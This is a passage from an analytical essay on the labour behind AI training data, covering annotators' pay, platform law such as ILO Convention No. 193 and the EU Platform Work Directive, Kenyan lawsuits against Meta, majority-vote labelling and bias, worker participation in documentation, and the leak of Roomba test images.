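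The problem is not confined to countries in crisis. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the American union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, combined a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over 52 weeks without a holiday. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. About a quarter also spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent of all respondents were paid for such time. Someone on the median wage and hours who waits eight hours unpaid earns less than $12 an hour at the desk. A union has an interest in these findings, and its respondents may have been unhappier than most. However, the study also includes a section on how much workers value the flexibility and accessibility of the work.

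Nobody has shown how much more the platforms could pay before their clients went elsewhere. Posada's 38 interviews show what happened to people's incomes but not to the platforms' margins. If the margins are thin, Zwolinski's warning is serious for any single country that sets a high minimum rate. It is much less serious for the demand that platforms pay workers what they have already earned and tell them why they were banned. Those obligations cost little, and it is hard to imagine a client leaving Venezuela because of them.

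### Doctors, lawyers and doctoral students

When Posada did his fieldwork, annotators mostly drew boxes around cars. Companies that build language models now also want people who can judge a legal argument or a proof. Yang found that workers with doctorates or similar qualifications in rich countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, while workers on general tasks often got as little as A$6 a day. At those rates, an expert could earn more in an hour than a general worker could in two months.

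The complaint about pay does not apply to people who get such work regularly, but they seem to be few. Yang's interviewees said the specialised tasks were rare and hard to get. The Pulitzer Center published an investigation of thousands of job advertisements for highly skilled AI tutors from Mindrift, a subsidiary of Toloka. It found that the companies behind such advertisements promised no work and used the people who signed up to show big technology firms that they had a workforce ready.

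Some of the experts also lack better options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and recent graduates with advanced degrees in a very difficult job market, along with people who have full-time jobs and want extra money. The man in Brighton who answered Outlier's advertisement started on $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage. AlgorithmWatch reports that in three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. With the training included, his pay works out at $11.25 an hour, below the legal minimum.

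Expert annotation therefore weakens only one part of Posada's case. It shows that data work need not be badly paid, so low pay can't be part of its definition. But the working terms are much the same at both ends of the market. Yang's workers had no employment contract, often didn't know which company they were working for, and had minimal rights to appeal against an assessment of their work. A well-paid expert can more easily afford to refuse these terms.

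The change may also hurt the workers Posada started with. Everyone Yang interviewed was getting less work as AI improved, and the remaining work was harder and slower. If software takes over drawing boxes around cars, better pay for that task will not help a family like María and Rogelio's for long.

### Platform law since June 2026

In 2020 Posada had to base his case on the ILO's general rights at work, because no treaty yet dealt with platforms. On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy, which Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The convention covers pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and the correct classification of workers.

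Two features of the convention matter especially for annotators. According to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, it applies whatever a worker's legal status, so a platform can't escape it by calling people freelancers. It also isn't limited to drivers and couriers, as Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists online freelancing and data work among the kinds of work the convention addresses. This largely answers the complaint that rules about AI and work leave out the people who make AI.

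The ILO convention on platform work does not protect anyone yet. Governments must still decide whether to ratify it and put it into national law (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026). The United States, where Scale AI is based, has ratified very few ILO conventions.

The European Union has gone further within its own territory. Its Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to change their laws. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. These rights could have helped Juan, who lost his account and two weeks' wages without learning why. But the directive covers only work done in the EU, wherever the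 platform is based. It would protect an annotator in Lisbon but not one in Caracas who labelled the same pictures for the same German carmaker.

A law could instead apply to the companies that buy data work. Since 2017 France has required its largest companies to identify and prevent serious human rights violations by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. A similar duty for data work would give the Partnership on AI's guidelines the legal force they lack and cover workers in countries that never ratify Convention No. 193. It would depend on companies disclosing, or at least knowing, who labels their data.

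Kenyan courts have begun to deal with the same problem. Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions. Meta's lawyers argued that a Kenyan court could not try the company because it was not registered there. The employment court rejected this argument in February 2023, and the court of appeal dismissed Meta's appeal in September 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, counted three lawsuits against Meta still under way in March 2026. Motaung removed harmful posts rather than labelling training data, but an annotator whose client is abroad faces the same question of jurisdiction.

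On 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026), citing a letter to Sama's creditors, reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Opponents of labour regulation can fairly cite this as a case in which enforcing rights led to people losing their jobs. However, the lawsuits are Sama's own explanation, and the loss of the Meta contract seven months earlier had already eliminated more than a thousand of those jobs. The liquidation also makes the Kenyan rulings on jurisdiction more valuable, because these claimants can still pursue Meta. If they could sue only their direct employer, they would now have to seek payment alongside Sama's other creditors.

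## Bias, power and worker participation

A data worker with a contract, a living wage and the right to sue could still have no influence over what the labels mean. Posada wants her to have that influence too. His opponents on this point are a different group, engineers with good reasons to want less of the annotators' own judgement in the data.

### Annotators as a source of error

Christoph Hube, Besnik Fetahu and Ujwal Gadiraju made the engineers' case with a 2019 experiment in which crowdworkers judged whether statements on divisive topics were neutral or biased. Workers with strong opinions on a topic tended to give biased answers, and experienced workers also failed to set their opinions aside. A model trained on such labels could learn the annotators' politics along with the task, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce the bias.

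Some labels also have to be uniform. Cecilia, who annotated images for Tasksource, told Miceli and Posada that her trainers wanted her to think "like a machine and not like a human". The trainers explained that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car would treat it as one. A client with such a task needs many workers to give the same correct label, and their views on the police don't help with that.

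Majority voting is a cheap way to get accurate labels. If five annotators each have an 80 per cent chance of labelling a vehicle correctly and make mistakes independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is 94 per cent. But this works only if there is a right answer and each annotator is more likely than not to find it. If a post contains a coded insult that each annotator has a 40 per cent chance of recognising, the majority will catch it only 32 per cent of the time, less often than a single annotator would.

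### Three votes against two

Gonzalo, a Venezuelan annotator, gave Miceli and Posada the example of a post that read "kick the latinos out". He said the requesters would not count it as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If three of five annotators judged this post acceptable and two judged it hateful, majority voting would record it as "not hateful". A model trained on that dataset could not distinguish the post from one that all five found harmless.

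Suppose the platform pays five cents for a label that matches the majority and nothing for any other. One of the two dissenters sees a similar post. She finds it hateful but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that most of the others won't. An honest label would earn her 1.5 cents on average, and the opposite label 3.5 cents. If both dissenters choose the label that pays more on average, the next vote is five to nothing, and the client sees perfect agreement even though nobody has changed their mind.

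The three platforms that Miceli and Posada studied show workers the same item again later to test their consistency, and compare their answers with items that already have labels. They also seem to compare workers with one another and treat the most common answer as correct. This last check is less certain because the evidence comes from workers' accounts and earlier observations of Mechanical Turk. Workers do behave as if it exists, since many of their online groups circulate guides on how to match the majority's answers. The usual penalty is a lower accuracy score or a ban rather than a small loss of pay.

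### From bias to power

In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue that the attempt to control annotators' bias assumes that data should represent a single truth, that workers have enough freedom to depart from it, and that the data gets worse when they do. They reply that people always make data from some point of view, and that annotators mostly apply one chosen by clients and managers. They borrow the phrase "studying up" from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who urged her colleagues to study elites as well as the poor. In AI, studying up means examining the companies that order the labels.

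Miceli and colleagues use Facebook's "real name" policy as an example. In 2015 the company's software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as real and cancelled their accounts. An engineer looking for bias would add more Indigenous names to the training data. Miceli and colleagues would also ask who gets to decide what a real name is, and whether Facebook needs the policy at all. They make a similar point about face recognition that fails on dark-skinned women. Adding more of these women's faces to the training data would make the system more accurate, but police could then use it more effectively against people they already watch too closely.

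This is a commentary, not a systematic review. The researchers' claim that data is always biased is stronger than they need. If every dataset is biased, the word no longer distinguishes one with hardly any dark-skinned faces from a better one. They do concede that the bias approach is "not wrong" but insufficient, which is the better position. A mislabelled police car is an ordinary mistake, but a requester who decides that "kick the latinos out" is acceptable has made a choice, and calling the two dissenting annotators biased hides the requester's responsibility for it.

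The power view also creates a difficulty for Posada. The more the instructions determine the labels, the less it helps to hire annotators with different backgrounds, since they will all apply the same rules. Hube and colleagues found that workers' opinions also affect their labels, so the instructions don't control everything. But where they do, workers would need a say in writing them.

### Instructions in Argentina and Venezuela

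*The Data-Production Dispositif* examines how much the instructions control. "Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for a network of ideas, practices and objects that makes one way of seeing things appear natural. Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews with workers, managers and requesters between 2019 and 2021. They studied Alamo, an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires that hires people from poor neighbourhoods, and three platforms in Venezuela, where they also signed up and did tasks themselves.

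The two researchers found American assumptions throughout the instructions. "Foreign language" meant any language except English. One task told workers to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, categories that made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. In a task about racist images, the requester's rules excluded a meme that the researchers thought was clearly antisemitic. An engineer at a German computer vision company told them, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." By that definition, a label counts as noise even if the worker departed from the guidelines because they saw a fault in them.

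There were exceptions. One client of Alamo let workers invent their own labels for vehicles in a road video, and the workers argued about which Spanish words the client would consider neutral. The platform Clickrating let workers comment when they evaluated an algorithm's output.

The researchers acknowledge that their findings are tied to these companies and places. The study is strong evidence about who has authority over the meaning of the data. It cannot show how differently a model would behave if the workers had more authority, because the researchers did not compare the labels workers gave with those they would have given under different rules, or train a model on each set.

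### The evidence on disagreement, and models as annotators

Posada returned to the question with seven co-authors in *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026). They used a keyword search and then read abstracts and full texts to narrow 30,897 papers from seven computing conferences, held between 2020 and 2025, to 346, which three of the researchers sorted by theme. They conclude that majority voting silences minorities on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. They also found reports of workers hiding their own view and guessing what the requester wants because they fear not being paid.

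They cite a result that indicates the size of the problem. In a method called jury learning, developers choose the mix of people whose judgement a model should predict. Changing the mix altered 14 per cent of decisions about toxicity. That is a lot for a system that handles millions of comments, but the other 86 per cent of decisions stayed the same.

Munir and colleagues want datasets to preserve disagreement, for example by recording the full distribution of annotators' answers or their reasons. A website must still either remove a post or leave it up, so recording a three-to-two vote only postpones the decision. The advantage is that someone then has to choose openly how many objections are enough to remove a post.

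The review also covers how models are replacing annotators. Increasingly, models propose labels and people check them. People tend to accept plausible suggestions because disagreeing takes more effort, and they can check only a sample when a model produces millions of labels. In the last stage, one model judges another without an annotator. This would spare people some badly paid work, but it would also remove the workers whose views Posada wants to include, along with any bargaining power they had. The researchers propose that experts from the communities concerned keep a veto over automated labels.

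The selection of papers limits these conclusions. The researchers left out journals and most work from outside the large English-language conferences. Of the 346 papers, 187 came from CHI and CSCW, two conferences on how people use computers, and only 18 came from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where the researchers applied a stricter filter. Engineers who would defend majority voting are therefore probably underrepresented. The review is a good source for criticisms of the method but not for estimating how often it does harm.

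### A say in the paperwork

The most practical attempt to give workers some influence over instructions began at Alamo. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues, again including Posada, spent two and a half years working with Alamo and Action Data, a similar company in Sofia. They held 33 interviews, tested prototypes and ran five workshops to design better documents for annotation projects. They provided interpreters so that people could speak their own language, and made sure that managers didn't dominate the discussions.

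The usual documentation, such as a datasheet, describes a finished dataset for its users. The participants wanted documents where workers could read about the task, the team and the pay, and send feedback to the requester. Miceli and colleagues compare such documents to a city map, which a botanist and a shopper can both use for their own purposes. Roberto, the Venezuelan annotator in Posada's 2021 essay, could have used one to record his worry about people undressing in the pictures. But he worked for a platform, whereas both companies in this project had managers and offices. A feedback form also does not oblige the client to reply.

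Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) warn in *Power to the People?* that participation can easily benefit only the product. In the 1970s and 1980s, American companies involved office workers in designing office technology because it improved the technology and saved money, whether or not the workers benefited. Researchers in Scandinavia in the same period used participation to give workers more control over wages and tasks. Birhane and her colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, see the American pattern in a current toolkit for documenting datasets, which was developed to improve the data and gives participants fixed roles. A dataset documented perfectly with the toolkit could still be used to train a system that targets refugees.

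Their best counterexample is from New Zealand, where Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. They then refused to share the recordings with companies because they wanted to control the technology built from them. They could refuse because they held the data, whereas annotators on Hive keep none of the data they submit.

The warning applies to Posada's own work. He and Miceli argued that requesters should want to treat workers better because they would get better data and avoid scandals. The requesters they interviewed said that outsourcing companies with stable teams produced better labels than the cheaper platforms. But this argument supports listening to workers only when doing so improves the product. For example, if Roberto had persuaded his client that the residents hadn't consented, the client might have lost the pictures.

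### Organising first

In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru put workers' power before consultation. They argued that AI ethics researchers had concentrated on removing bias and increasing transparency, but should make ending labour exploitation central to their work. Companies can build harmful systems partly because labour is cheap, so fewer such systems would be worth building if workers could demand better terms. They asked researchers to support workers organising across borders and to plan their studies with workers.

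The economic prediction is doubtful because more expensive labour would hold back useful systems as well as harmful ones, and labour costs matter less as models take over the labelling. A better reason to start with organising is that a feedback channel is useless to workers if the platform can ban them for asking a question. Alamo's employees organised before anyone invited them to a workshop, and won fixed salaries and benefits. They also won the right to work from home in 2020, though the pandemic probably helped.

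Some researchers now let organised workers shape their research. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) worked with the African Content Moderators Union, whose leaders were co-authors. Together they identified 17 companies operating in 43 African countries. The union members' experience was essential because the companies change names and sometimes describe the work as "call centre services". Members also helped write a questionnaire, which 81 people answered. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 52 reported fear of reprisal for speaking up and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements.

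These answers help explain why workers' observations rarely reach anyone outside. Pidoux and colleagues make clear that the respondents are not a representative sample of the industry. The union distributed the questionnaire through its own network, almost all respondents who gave a location were in Kenya, and 67 of the 81 were unemployed. The union hasn't solved the problem of getting workers heard. It has been unable to register formally, and several of its spokespeople can no longer find work in the industry.

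The Data Workers' Inquiry goes further by employing data workers as researchers. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli explains that she wanted the workers whom academics usually study to do the research themselves.

### Photographs from a robot vacuum

Posada also claims that workers see ethical problems that others miss. A case that Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2022 is a good test of this claim. Guo obtained 15 screenshots that Venezuelan gig workers had posted to closed online groups in 2020. Test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum had taken the pictures inside people's homes, and one showed a woman on the toilet. The maker, iRobot, had sent the images to Scale AI for labelling.

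iRobot replied that the pictures came from special development robots that it never sold to consumers. The people using them were employees or paid testers who had agreed in writing to send video to the company, and it was up to them to keep anything sensitive out of the robot's way. The company said it would stop working with the supplier responsible for the leak.

The pictures resemble those in Posada's 2021 essay, though nothing shows that they come from the same project.

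In January 2023 several iRobot testers told Guo that they felt misled because they had not understood that people would view the footage. One of the workers in the essay had guessed that the residents in the pictures there did not understand this either. An annotator who had only the pictures could therefore identify a weakness in this kind of consent that a company with signed agreements either overlooked or accepted.

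The case supports Posada less well in another respect. iRobot knew that its robots were filming in homes, so the workers had not discovered a secret, and some of them violated the residents' privacy by posting the pictures. The lack of a safe way to raise concerns may explain why workers discussed such tasks in private groups, but they could have done so without sharing a picture of a woman on the toilet. Annotators are well placed to notice problems because they look at pictures that hardly anyone else sees. They still need rules about what they may do with those pictures, and someone outside the platform to report problems to.

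### Workers who disagree, and everyone else

Even if workers could speak safely, they would not all agree. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) show in *Reimagining Data Work* how hard it can be for people with a lot in common to agree. They invited activists, journalists and researchers to annotate news reports about the murder of women, and 79 people from 35 countries took part. At the first workshop, held in three languages, the participants could not agree whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The English example "passionate outburst" became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse such murders.

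The organisers held separate workshops in Spanish and English and divided people into small regional groups, rather than putting the matter to a vote. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, reached what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement on categories for one context. The English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it harder to agree. The participants also noticed things the organisers had missed, including six more problems in an article the team had already annotated.

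This lends some support to Posada's claim about knowledge, but the participants weren't outsourced data workers. They shared feminist commitments, and the organisers paid them 60 dollars for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop. Annotators on a platform may have only the platform in common, and no client has shown that it would pay for discussions on this scale.

People other than data workers also have a stake in the labels, including the testers in iRobot's pictures, people whose posts a moderation system removes and refugees whom a camera identifies. Birhane and colleagues add that participation organised by a company can't replace democratic decisions on matters such as law enforcement. Sometimes the data is about the workers themselves, as when Alamo's staff had to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents to train software that detects fakes. Their managers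 had to reassure them, but a non-disclosure agreement limited what they could say about the client's plans.

The weight their judgement deserves therefore depends on the question. Data workers have the strongest claim to be heard on bans, unpaid work and exposure to disturbing pictures. Venezuelan workers know better than a requester in California whether a phrase is hateful in Venezuela, but so do other Venezuelans. Data workers have no special right to decide whether a distant city should use face recognition, though they should be able to refuse to help build it. Miceli recalls meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria, some barely out of childhood, who were labelling satellite images for drones. They could refuse that work on principle only if someone told them what the images were for and they could afford to lose the job.
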